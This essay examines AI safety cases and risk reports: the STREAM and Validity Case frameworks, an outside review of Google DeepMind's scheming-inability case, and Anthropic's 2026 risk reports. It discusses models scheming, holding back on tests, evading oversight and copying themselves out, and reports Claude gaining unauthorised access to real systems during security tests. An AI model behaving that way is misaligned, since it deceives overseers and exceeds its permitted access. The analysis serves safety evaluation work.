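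STREAM's design also limits the disclosures it can include. McCaslin and colleagues wanted different reviewers to grade a report similarly, and they did not want to give safety teams much more work than a rigorous evaluation already involves. Reviewers can easily agree on whether a report states the number of questions, but they will agree less often on which unknown its conclusion depends on. Identifying that unknown may also require another study.

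### The Validity Case

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, focus mainly on the gap between documentation and justification. They discuss AI systems that make claims about people, such as job applicants and patients, but not dangerous-capability evaluations. They propose a "Validity Case", which sets out the evidence for each claim that an institution relies on.

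In their main example, an employer uses a model that accurately predicts whether employees will stay for a year. Managers treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence and reject the applicant. But people also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers, so the employer has evidence about how long people stay and none about diligence. It also has no evidence that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment. Evaluators make similar inferences when they go from "failed the test" to "cannot do this" and then to "safe to release", and each inference needs its own support.

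Mukundan and colleagues give a formal reason why more data of the same kind may not help. Let *o* be what people observe and *z* the hidden explanation. A model of both can take the form p(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o), where p(o) describes the observations and q(z | o) is an assumption about how they relate to the explanation. Different choices of q fit the observations equally well, so people cannot tell from the observations which is right. Similarly, when an AI model fails to break in, evaluators cannot tell from more failed runs whether it lacks the ability or only an essential tool, but they could tell from a run with the tool.

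Mukundan and colleagues write that completing a documentation checklist "cannot establish" the connection between evidence and claim. Their case consists of seven questions: what exactly is claimed, what the measurements mean, what could undermine the inference, why the evidence applies in this setting, how much reliance it justifies, who must answer a challenge, and when reliance must change. The third comes closest to a known-unknowns section, because in answering it the institution must report unresolved ambiguity.

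An assessor then decides what the institution may do. If a claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it. If the claim is meaningful but the evidence for it is too weak, the institution must gather more, narrow the claim's use or stop relying on it. If the evidence supports a limited use, only that use may go ahead. If the evidence contradicts the claim or an important assumption fails, the institution must suspend its reliance on the claim and reconsider past decisions.

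Unlike STREAM, this procedure attaches a consequence to an unanswered question. When several explanations remain credible, the assessor asks whether the same action would be justified under each, so certainty is not required. In the water company example, the procedure might permit a trial with a few vetted security firms, which could be acceptable even if the model can break in. It would not permit a release that anyone can download, because that is acceptable only if the model cannot break in.

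The Validity Case is still a proposal, and Mukundan and colleagues say it needs testing to see whether assessors reach consistent decisions and whether those decisions are better than those made under existing oversight. They also apply their warning to their own template, which "alone provides no assurance" once completed. The assessor must understand the subject, see the evidence and be independent of the institution that wants to rely on it.

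## The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

The independent assessor that Mukundan and colleagues propose would need a written argument to assess. Google DeepMind published one in May 2025, in which Mary Phuong and colleagues argued that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities to cause severe harm by "scheming", or covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The following April, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), a critique by a team of outsiders, listed 20 defeaters, ten of which Google DeepMind had already named. Google DeepMind had still concluded that the case would hold for the near future, without explaining why the risk from those ten was acceptable.

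### The two-ability argument

The safety case is an inability argument. It claims that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had two abilities, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. The first is "stealth", the ability to act against its developer's wishes without people noticing, which the model would need at the level of the most skilled humans. The second is "situational awareness", the ability to know and use facts about itself and its surroundings, such as that it is an AI running on a company's computers. The model would need only a basic level of this.

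Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which restates the argument, lists three ways a model might cause such harm: by sabotaging code, research or people's decisions. Five stealth tests were meant to show whether the model could pursue a hidden aim while someone was watching, and researchers compared its results with those of a few people. Eleven situational awareness tests were meant to show whether the model could work out facts about its own setup and act on them.

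With this argument, the developer doesn't have to prove that the model has good aims. The argument also allows for some error in the tests. If there is a 10% chance that the model has each ability despite failing the tests, and the two chances are independent, the chance that it has both is 1%. If either ability alone were enough for severe harm, the relevant figure would be the chance that it has at least one, which is 19%.

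Barrett and colleagues think that either ability may be enough. Somebody may tell a model what it would otherwise have to find out, and a model does not need to hide what it is doing if the staff approve of it. The reviewers recommend that the case show both abilities are absent. The two chances are also unlikely to be independent, because a model that deliberately did badly would fail both sets of tests. The 1% could then be as high as 10%.

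### How Assurance 2.0 treats doubt

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for critical computer systems. Bloomfield also took part in the review. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) summarises the method as three perspectives. The positive perspective is a sound argument for safety, the negative one is a search for defeaters, and the residual one covers the defeaters that remain.

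*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires every step to be deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true. This often means adding a "side-claim". In the water company example, "the model cannot exploit the software" and "the model cannot deceive the employees" together show that the model cannot get in, but only if there is no other way in. The side-claim states that condition explicitly, so a reviewer can challenge it.

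Evidence must also separate a claim from its opposite. One measure that *Assurance 2.0* recommends compares P(e | c), the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, with P(e | ¬c), the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

Suppose an incapable model would fail a test 95% of the time and a capable one 5% of the time. A failure then scores 0.9, which is strong evidence of inability. If a capable model would instead fail 60% of the time, because of poor tools or because it held back, a failure scores only about 0.23.

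When a reviewer attaches a defeater to a claim, that claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported until somebody refutes the defeater or changes the case to deal with it. A single unresolved defeater about a minor test can therefore leave the top-level claim, "the system is safe", without support.

Bloomfield and Rushby had systems like aircraft flight controls in mind. They believe justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, which nobody has for a large language model. Under this method, any safety case based mainly on tests of such a model starts at a disadvantage.

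### The steps of the review

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Google DeepMind explained what it meant by its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. This was less contact than METR had with Anthropic when reviewing its risk reports.

The team began by studying the method, since some members had never worked on a safety case. Each member then read Google DeepMind's case alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid being swayed by the others. These first notes contained many of the concerns that the team later worked out in detail, and a few that it never pursued. One of the concerns it didn't pursue was that the case is presented as an inability argument but relies on human oversight, so part of it is really an argument that people would catch a scheming model.

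Next, the reviewers examined the scope and logic of the case. Two of them each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters in every claim and then criticised each other's work. The team also wrote its own description of the system, listing eleven components, including the language model, its memory and tools, the software that monitors it and the people who approve its work. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the tests had covered only the language model. The other components matter because, for instance, a model with a memory can build up knowledge that it would not show in a single test session.

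The team then worked out four routes to severe harm:

- A misaligned model weakens safety systems that a later model exploits.
- Staff rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand their own systems.
- A misaligned model causes the harm directly.
- An employee gives a model too much access by mistake.

The routes that start with staff do not require a misaligned model or either of the two abilities. They are still relevant to the main claim in Google DeepMind's diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", because that claim is not limited to scheming. They seem irrelevant to a case about scheming alone. The claim in the paper's text is narrower, and the reviewers recommend narrowing the diagram to match.

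After this, some members weighed the test results while others checked the theory behind the argument. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on these tasks, and weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. Only two of the five stealth tests provided much support. Nine of the eleven awareness tests measured the same ability, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They gave no numerical scores because they thought these would be too subjective, and they found the process of weighing the results more useful than the judgments it produced.

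The last step was to write three "counter-cases", which are arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. The objections are to its reliance on test results, its reliance on human oversight, and its lack of evidence about how the company itself manages safety.

The objection to test results applies well beyond this case. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failure is only about 50%. Aircraft makers need a catastrophic failure rate below one in a billion hours, and a billion hours of testing would take around 115,000 years. Knowledge of a system's design, which AI developers have little of, greatly reduces the testing needed. Engineers who are already 95% confident that a system has no critical faults can expect about 10*n* more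 hours without a critical failure after *n* hours without one.

### What the safety case left out

Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the safety case had supported the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a piece of research. The model's official description cites the safety case, but Google DeepMind's safety framework calls its work on misalignment exploratory.

The safety case also did not define severe harm. In another paper from 2025, Google DeepMind described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers needed a threshold, so they defined severe harm as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties.

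The safety case also did not clearly define the system or its setting. The reviewers did not know whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or included its tools and memory. "Internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. A mistake could do far more damage if the system were used throughout Google, so the evidence would have to be stronger.

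The safety case was informally meant to cover the model's immediate successors within four months, with no measurable condition that would end its validity sooner. Developers are trying to make their models better at planning and at understanding their surroundings because customers want both, and this progress could undermine the case. By November 2025, Google DeepMind had tested the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 3 of 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. The company concluded that the model was still below its capability thresholds for this risk. But Phuong and colleagues had described thresholds in the safety case as "somewhat arbitrary", so it is hard to say how much safety margin remained.

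Finally, Google DeepMind did not say how confident it was in the main claim or which parts of the argument it considered weakest. A meaningful percentage would have been hard to produce. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, an earlier paper with the same lead author as the review, 95% confidence in one small part of a cyberattack safety case required about 99.3% confidence in each of that part's seven elements. Barnett and Thiergart's list of assumptions has the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending the formulas behind this figure for general use. Naming the weakest parts would have been much easier, and the reviewers would have accepted that as a minimum.

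### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The argument requires exceptional stealth because it assumes that ordinary oversight stops everyone who lacks it. This assumption appears in the diagram as "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", with "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence. Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph of support in the paper, with the claim that oversight has historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company.

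The reviewers offer two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. The reviewers put the losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more. The article they cite gives £2.3 billion as an upper estimate, but even half of that would exceed the $1 billion they count as severe. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, which is less than half of the reviewers' threshold.

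At both companies, a single harmful change got through the normal checks, so nobody needed exceptional stealth. If severe harm starts at $1 billion, the CrowdStrike failure alone shows that the premise, taken literally, is false.

The comparison with a scheming model is weaker, because both failures were accidents and the paragraph in the paper is about sabotage. A saboteur has to worry that colleagues will ask why a change was made, while an engineer who makes an honest mistake can explain the change without lying. Companies also make many software changes, so one disastrous accident is weak evidence of how often a deliberate attempt would succeed. But a saboteur can choose the most damaging change, and these two cases show that checks can miss a harmful change even when nobody has disguised it.

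The reviewers mention a closer comparison, Société Générale, only in passing. A trader at the French bank deliberately hid unauthorised positions that cost it billions of euros in 2008. Whether this refutes the premise depends on how skilled he was at hiding them.

Even a perfect human example would not show how well people can oversee AI. The reviewers note that AI systems can produce more work than anyone can check. In one of Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without the people noticing.

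The missing definition of severe harm also affects these counterexamples. If the term means significant harm to humanity, neither a costly computer outage nor a bank's trading loss contradicts the premise. Google DeepMind could defend the premise by choosing that definition, but its safety case would then not cover disasters on the scale of the CrowdStrike failure.

### Defeaters that stayed open

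The reviewers note that Google DeepMind had already identified ten of the 20 defeaters they list. The table shows most of these ten, with the reviewers' suggested remedies.

| Doubt that Google DeepMind had listed | Reviewers' remedy |
|---|---|
| AI may act faster than people, or have more chances to cause harm | Assume that less stealth is enough, or make a stronger case for oversight |
| Companies may oversee AI less well than they oversee staff | Show that oversight will be at least as strong |
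| Commercial pressure may weaken oversight | Limit the claim to settings with specified oversight |
| The stealth tests may be too hard or too specific | Add tests, or argue that the results apply more widely |
| The model may have held back, or might do better with improved tools | No separate remedy |
| The human results used for comparison were few and noisy | No separate remedy |

Google DeepMind did part of what Merton asked for, since it stated what it did not know and connected most of these doubts to particular claims. But it drew its conclusion without waiting for answers, some of which would have been fairly easy to get. For example, more people could have taken the stealth tests. Google DeepMind could also have limited the claim to settings with specified oversight without any new research. It is much harder to find out whether the model held back.

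Bloomfield and Rushby let an open defeater stand as a residual doubt only when the flaw is insignificant and somebody explicitly accepts it. Their earlier report, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), uses the example of a system that can tolerate two faults. The system's designers have to ask what happens if a third occurs, how likely that is and how much harm it would do. They may then accept the risk, but they must do so consciously and record the decision in the safety case.

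Engineers can often calculate such a risk. If three independent parts each fail on one flight in 1,000, all three will fail together on about one flight in a billion. Google DeepMind has no comparable figure for how likely companies are to oversee AI less well than they oversee staff.

The 2022 report also allows some residual risks because they are "unavoidable", which is a looser standard than insignificance. The possibility that a model held back is unavoidable at present, but it is significant because it could undermine the results of both sets of tests. If developers could accept any doubt that nobody knows how to remove, they could accept nearly all the doubts that are hard to resolve.

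Barrett and colleagues assumed that Google DeepMind considered its open defeaters acceptable risks. They found no estimate of how large those risks were and no explanation of why they were acceptable. Without these, the ten defeaters were unanswered questions, and under Assurance 2.0 the main claim was unsupported.

The reviewers were asking for a risk assessment that their own method, Assurance 2.0, requires for each residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* had found that the method gives no procedure for this assessment. The paper adds that novel harms make the task harder, because nobody can measure the risk of something they cannot foresee.

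That paper also tried quantifying doubts. It had 50 copies of a small language model estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters in a cyberattack safety case was justified. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The other was 19%, for the possibility that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. Repeated runs gave similar answers, which shows that the language model was consistent but not that its estimates were right.

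Google DeepMind could therefore reasonably have declined to give a number. It could still have explained, in a few sentences about each defeater, what would follow if the doubt were justified and why the company accepted that risk. Readers could then have judged whether the doubt was small enough to leave open.

### Google DeepMind's side

Barrett and colleagues praise the safety case for its clear argument and carefully thought-out tests, which Google DeepMind made public. They call it "unusually explicit" about its structure, its dependence on tests and some of its possible defeaters, compared with most of what developers publish about model safety. They add that its gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

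The company also has a good defence if the safety case was only research. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, which calls for documents that a research paper would not normally include. In its November 2025 report, Google DeepMind said it had no explicit criteria for accepting misalignment risk because methods for assessing misalignment were at an early stage. But two months earlier, Google DeepMind (2025) had announced that its updated framework covered "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", which are difficult to make about misalignment without criteria.

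Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review. On 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review, it added "tracked capability levels" to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.1 of the framework has one for stealth and situational awareness, so both abilities remain part of how the company assesses its models.

Without a reply from Google DeepMind, the review is only half of the intended process. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares this approach to a trial, where the biases of the prosecution and the defence largely correct each other, but that works only if the defence gets to answer. Google DeepMind might have been able to refute some of the 20 defeaters with information it had not published.

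The reviewers also worry that public criticism could discourage developers from sharing their safety cases. Google DeepMind's candour made the reviewers' work easier, since half of their list came from the company's own paper. A developer that published no defeaters would have given them less to quote, even with a worse safety case.

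## Anthropic's risk reports of 2026 and an unknown that was not listed

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, so readers can compare what it did not know in February 2026 with what it had found out by August. In February it expected its tests of automated research to stop working as models improved, and by August they largely had. But the most serious correction in August concerned something the February report had left out. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse had not been running on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors talked to its models.

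### What Anthropic claimed in February

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 was the first under the version of its safety policy that dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. It covered all the company's models and safeguards together, including models that only its staff used, and rated four catastrophic risks.

| Risk | Main grounds | Rating in February |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model inside an organisation | The leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, probably has no dangerous, coherent goals | Very low but not negligible |
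| Automated research and development | Opus 4.6 is far from fully automating research in key fields | Very low |
| Existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Safeguards on the more capable models | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Opus 4.6 cannot yet give experts or novices enough help | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The worry about automated research is that AI could speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power between or within countries. If the AI also had dangerous goals, it could cause a catastrophe itself. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 could complete long software tasks to a high standard, but judged it far from able to replace researchers. Anthropic hoped to develop new assessment methods, "especially as current methods saturate". A test saturates when models do so well on it that scores can no longer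 show improvement.

For existing kinds of weapons, Anthropic relied heavily on classifiers, separate programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. It paid outsiders to find ways around them and searched for universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past the safeguards on a wide range of dangerous questions. Its staff also vetted users it had exempted from the classifiers. For new kinds of weapons, which could do far more damage than COVID-19, it called the threat model "inherently uncertain".

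The unknowns in this summary concern what the models can do and whether a clever user could trick the classifiers. Anthropic did not raise the more basic question of whether the classifiers were running for every unvetted user.

### METR's review of the automated research claim

In May METR published a review of the report's section on automated research. Anthropic had given METR some non-public material. METR mainly objected that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and many of METR's criticisms concerned a survey in which Anthropic's staff described their use of the model.

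One problem was the number of people who answered. Suppose a company asks a random sample of 20 researchers whether a model could do their job, and all 20 say no. The upper limit on the share of all researchers who would say yes is about 14%, as with the 20 failed runs in the water company example. A single yes among the 20 would raise it to about 22%.

METR found that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted one missing response to a question as a negative response. Such an error matters more in a small survey than in a large one, because the person who did not answer may be the only one who was unsure.

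METR also criticised how the questions were framed and the lack of finer response options. If people can only say whether a model could replace a researcher, the survey cannot distinguish a model that does a tenth of the work from one that does half. A survey that METR (2026) published the same month shows that the choice of question matters too. Participants reported that AI tools had made them three times as fast (the median answer), but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected the figure for speed to be higher, and had tentative reasons to doubt the size of all these estimates.

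The review also identified a gap in the argument. Anthropic had argued that its model could not fully automate research, but research could accelerate substantially before full automation. If AI does half of a project's work in almost no time and people do the other half at their old speed, the project takes half as long, even though the model is far from able to replace the researchers. In practice the gain could be smaller, because experiments also need computing power.

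### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, mostly because of evidence that appeared after the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. In an updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR considered changes that Anthropic was planning to make and still found the support inadequate.

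This verdict complicates the case for requiring developers to list and answer their unknowns before they claim safety. In February, such a rule would have made Anthropic ask whether its staff's answers tracked the real effect on research, and whether research could speed up greatly without full automation. Anthropic would have had to withhold its "very low" rating until it had answered both questions. Since the rating was right, a critic could say the rule would only have delayed a true statement.

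But nobody could have known this from the evidence in the report. The lack of reports of automated research also became evidence only once many people had used the model. A developer can learn from a release that a model is harmless, but if the model is dangerous, the release itself may cause the harm.

The rule would not necessarily have stopped the release either. Anthropic could have claimed only that Opus 4.6 was far from fully automating research, and left open how much the model was speeding research up, which was the question that mattered by August.

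### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August was published on the 14th and covered events up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the fullest account of the report's correction on biological weapons. Anthropic released its first models with bioweapon classifiers in May 2025, but ran its human-feedback platforms without them until April 2026. On these platforms, people talk to the models and rate their answers, usually to produce training data.

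Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges, or some 2,700 each. Most could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers. Outside companies had hired and vetted them, but many of those companies could not have screened out even "CB-1 threat actors", presumably the individuals and small groups in the threat model for existing kinds of weapons. In February, Anthropic had described manually vetting users who were exempt from the classifiers. The contractors were in effect exempt too, but Anthropic had not vetted them.

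The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged conversations left no record to review. A developer that checked its logs for misuse would have found nothing, whether or not misuse had occurred.

Anthropic acknowledged in August that its first report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". When it published that first report, the classifiers had been off on these platforms for about nine months, and they stayed off for another two.

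### What the search of the transcripts found

After learning of the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the human users had sent and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. Another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to get a model to misbehave, and the remaining 62 came from neither source.

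Staff read all 62, plus a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. According to The Next Web, they found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could be used for both good and harm. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is good evidence about the 62 transcripts, but weaker evidence about the 378 from red-teaming. If 34 of those had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would still have missed them all about 5% of the time. A real attacker would also have been hardest to spot in red-teaming, where dangerous questions are part of the job. Anthropic wrote that a threat actor could probably have been hired for a red-teaming role at one of its vendors before April 2026.

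The result also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic could estimate this with a positive control, by planting known harmful transcripts and counting how many the model finds. The search must also include the relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The scan found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, but it did not cover a further set of transcripts. A fourth case came to light in August, while staff were assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

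A second incident on the human-feedback platforms showed that contractors posed a real danger. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, which was exposed for about two weeks without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took the model itself or reached customer data.

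### The corrected rating

Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low", up from the "very low" it originally published. The Next Web does not name the risk category, but it must be existing kinds of weapons, because Anthropic had already rated the risk from new kinds as "low".

A risk rating covers what could have happened as well as what did, so it can rise even after a search finds no clear misuse. The search reduces the estimate of how much harm occurred, but the size of the gap increases the estimate of how much could have occurred.

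Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". The report describes at least one other monitoring failure. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document, lists it as unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources that nobody was monitoring.

### A higher rating for misalignment

Most news coverage focused instead on Anthropic raising its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. This threat model is the first in the August report, although SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) calls it the second and says it covers smaller hazards.

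The two ratings cover slightly different risks. The February category, sabotage, included innocent mistakes a model might make in high-stakes situations. Mowshowitz notes that the August category excludes honest mistakes. In that respect, Anthropic gave a higher rating to a narrower risk.

Anthropic attributed the increase to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in security tests. In the four incidents, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, but it had chosen low to allow for greater uncertainty.

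A calculation with invented figures shows why this can be sensible. Suppose a developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe is one in 100,000, and is 90% sure that the argument is sound. If the argument is wrong, the chance is one in 1,000. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about one in 9,200. That is about eleven times the developer's original figure, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A developer's rating should therefore depend heavily on how often arguments like its own fail.

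Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating and adds that it follows from Anthropic's own argument. One of the eight claims in that argument is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. The total risk is at least as high as this part of it, so it cannot be very low.

The August report also contains something close to a known-unknowns section for this risk. Under the heading "Limitations", Anthropic named four uncertainties:

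- Its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.
- Models may recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Some forms of misalignment may appear only in particular situations, and may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also stated that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities. The first entry is therefore specified ignorance, not just an ordinary limitation. But Anthropic treated all four open questions as residual doubts, since it reached its conclusion without resolving them and raised the rating by one step.

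Mowshowitz objects mainly to another of the eight claims, that the threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic works through eight routes to harm, such as a model copying itself out of the company or planting flaws in code to help a later model. Mowshowitz thinks ruling out these routes is weak evidence about the ones nobody listed, because Anthropic had prepared its defences with these eight in mind. He would find the eight routes more convincing as a sample if the company had built its defences before it learned which threats it had to face.

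### When the best tests stopped working

The third change concerned automated research. Anthropic judged that its models had not yet reached its threshold for this risk, but it was "less confident" of this than in earlier reports. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in ability. These tests, which it had expected to saturate in February, were no longer much help in judging Model 2, an unreleased model that the company's staff already used heavily.

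Anthropic's policy sets the threshold by the pace of progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version in force since July has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Even a harder version of a saturated software skills test would provide little evidence about this, because it would measure what a model can do on its own rather than how fast a company of people and models makes progress.

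Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

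The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than any realistic error in such an estimate. If the standard error were 10% of the estimate, and errors in either direction were equally likely, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be about 44%. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high would lower this chance, but not enough for it to say confidently that the threshold had not been reached.

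In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, one step above February's rating. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which serves as an early warning. If they had, Anthropic had missed its own warning, though this would not have meant that a catastrophe was likely.

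METR also studied the pace of work at Anthropic in October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the result as capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the published evidence as showing that the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic stated in a filing to investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

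### What a known-unknowns section could have caught

A known-unknowns section would have been most useful for the saturated tests, because Anthropic expected that problem. In February, Anthropic expressed it as a hope for the future, which had no effect on the rating. Written as an open question, it might have read, "What will we use to judge our next model if it gets nearly everything right on our current tests?" Anthropic would then have needed an answer before it rated the next model. The section would have given the company a reason to start work on a better test in February, though it would not have produced one itself.

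Anthropic had already written down its doubt about the factor of two and needed only to publish it. Instead, the public version was more definite than the private one. A company may have good reasons to conceal how it speeds up its research, but "we may already have passed the threshold" reveals little that a competitor could use.

It is harder for a developer to list the weaknesses in its own staff survey, because people who doubted their survey would probably have changed it. METR found these weaknesses by reading the report and some additional material. An outside reader may be more useful for finding flaws in an argument than a longer list of unknowns from the original writers.

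Outside reviewers who rely on a company's own report can test its argument thoroughly, but they have little chance of discovering that a safeguard is switched off if the company does not know it either. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was relatively lightweight and relied only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but did neither.

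The same is true of a more unusual check. Anthropic gave a copy of its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft report misrepresented or left out what the company knew. In a 24-minute review, the model criticised one part as too reassuring and objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that the model considered among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not have time to address them fully. Even if readers trust a Claude model to review an assessment of Claude models, this check only compares the report with what the company knows. It can find known information that the report leaves out, but it is much less likely to find what nobody in the company knows.

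Merton's critics would call the classifier gap unspecified ignorance. An ordinary list of open questions would almost certainly have missed it, because nobody lists a doubt about a safeguard they believe is working. A fixed question could have caught it: "By which routes can people reach our models, and have we confirmed that the classifiers run on each of them?" To answer, staff would have had to send a dangerous test message through a contractor's account and check that the classifier had blocked it, rather than the model refusing on its own, since a refusal could hide the missing classifier.

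This works only if the list of routes is complete. If the February report's writers had drawn up the list, they might have left out the human-feedback platforms again. Records of computing use would be a better starting point, because 133 million exchanges use computing power whether or not anyone considers them a risk. A similar test could have shown that the supposedly isolated security tests were connected to the internet.

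No question of this type covers every gap, so some gaps have to be found and corrected after publication. Anthropic learned of the stolen access key from an outside tip, and it found the fourth security incident while preparing files for somebody else. Such discoveries are partly luck, but a company can make them more likely by accepting tips, sharing its records with outsiders and correcting old ratings when it learns something new. Doing so also puts the company at a disadvantage. The Next Web points out that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, and readers cannot tell whether those companies have no such gaps or have not looked for them.

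## Decisions taken when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

Anthropic raised its August ratings partly because it trusted its own arguments less. Besides rating risk, a developer must decide what to do with a model while nobody knows whether it has a dangerous capability. Anthropic and OpenAI have both followed a precautionary rule, under which a developer that cannot rule out a capability applies the safeguards meant for a model that has it. Under this rule, work on the model can continue, whereas Barnett and Thiergart's halting rule would stop it.

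### Two rules for the same test results

The alternative is to add safeguards only once tests have shown that the model is dangerous. In the example of the invented water company, the capability threshold is a 10% success rate. Under the precautionary rule, the developer adds safeguards unless it is 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%, whereas under the alternative it adds them only when it is 95% confident that the rate is above 10%.

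| Length of test | Precautionary rule: add safeguards after | Waiting for proof: add safeguards after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 runs | Any result, even no successes | 5 or more successes |
| 60 runs | 2 or more successes | 11 or more successes |

When a model succeeds in 2 to 10 of 60 runs, the two rules lead to opposite decisions. They also give developers different incentives for how much to test. Under the precautionary rule, a developer that wants to avoid safeguards needs a long test, because 20 runs can never rule out the capability. If safeguards are required only after proof of danger, the developer does better with a short test. For a model with a true success rate of 20%, twice the threshold, a 20-run test would fail to trigger safeguards about 63% of the time.

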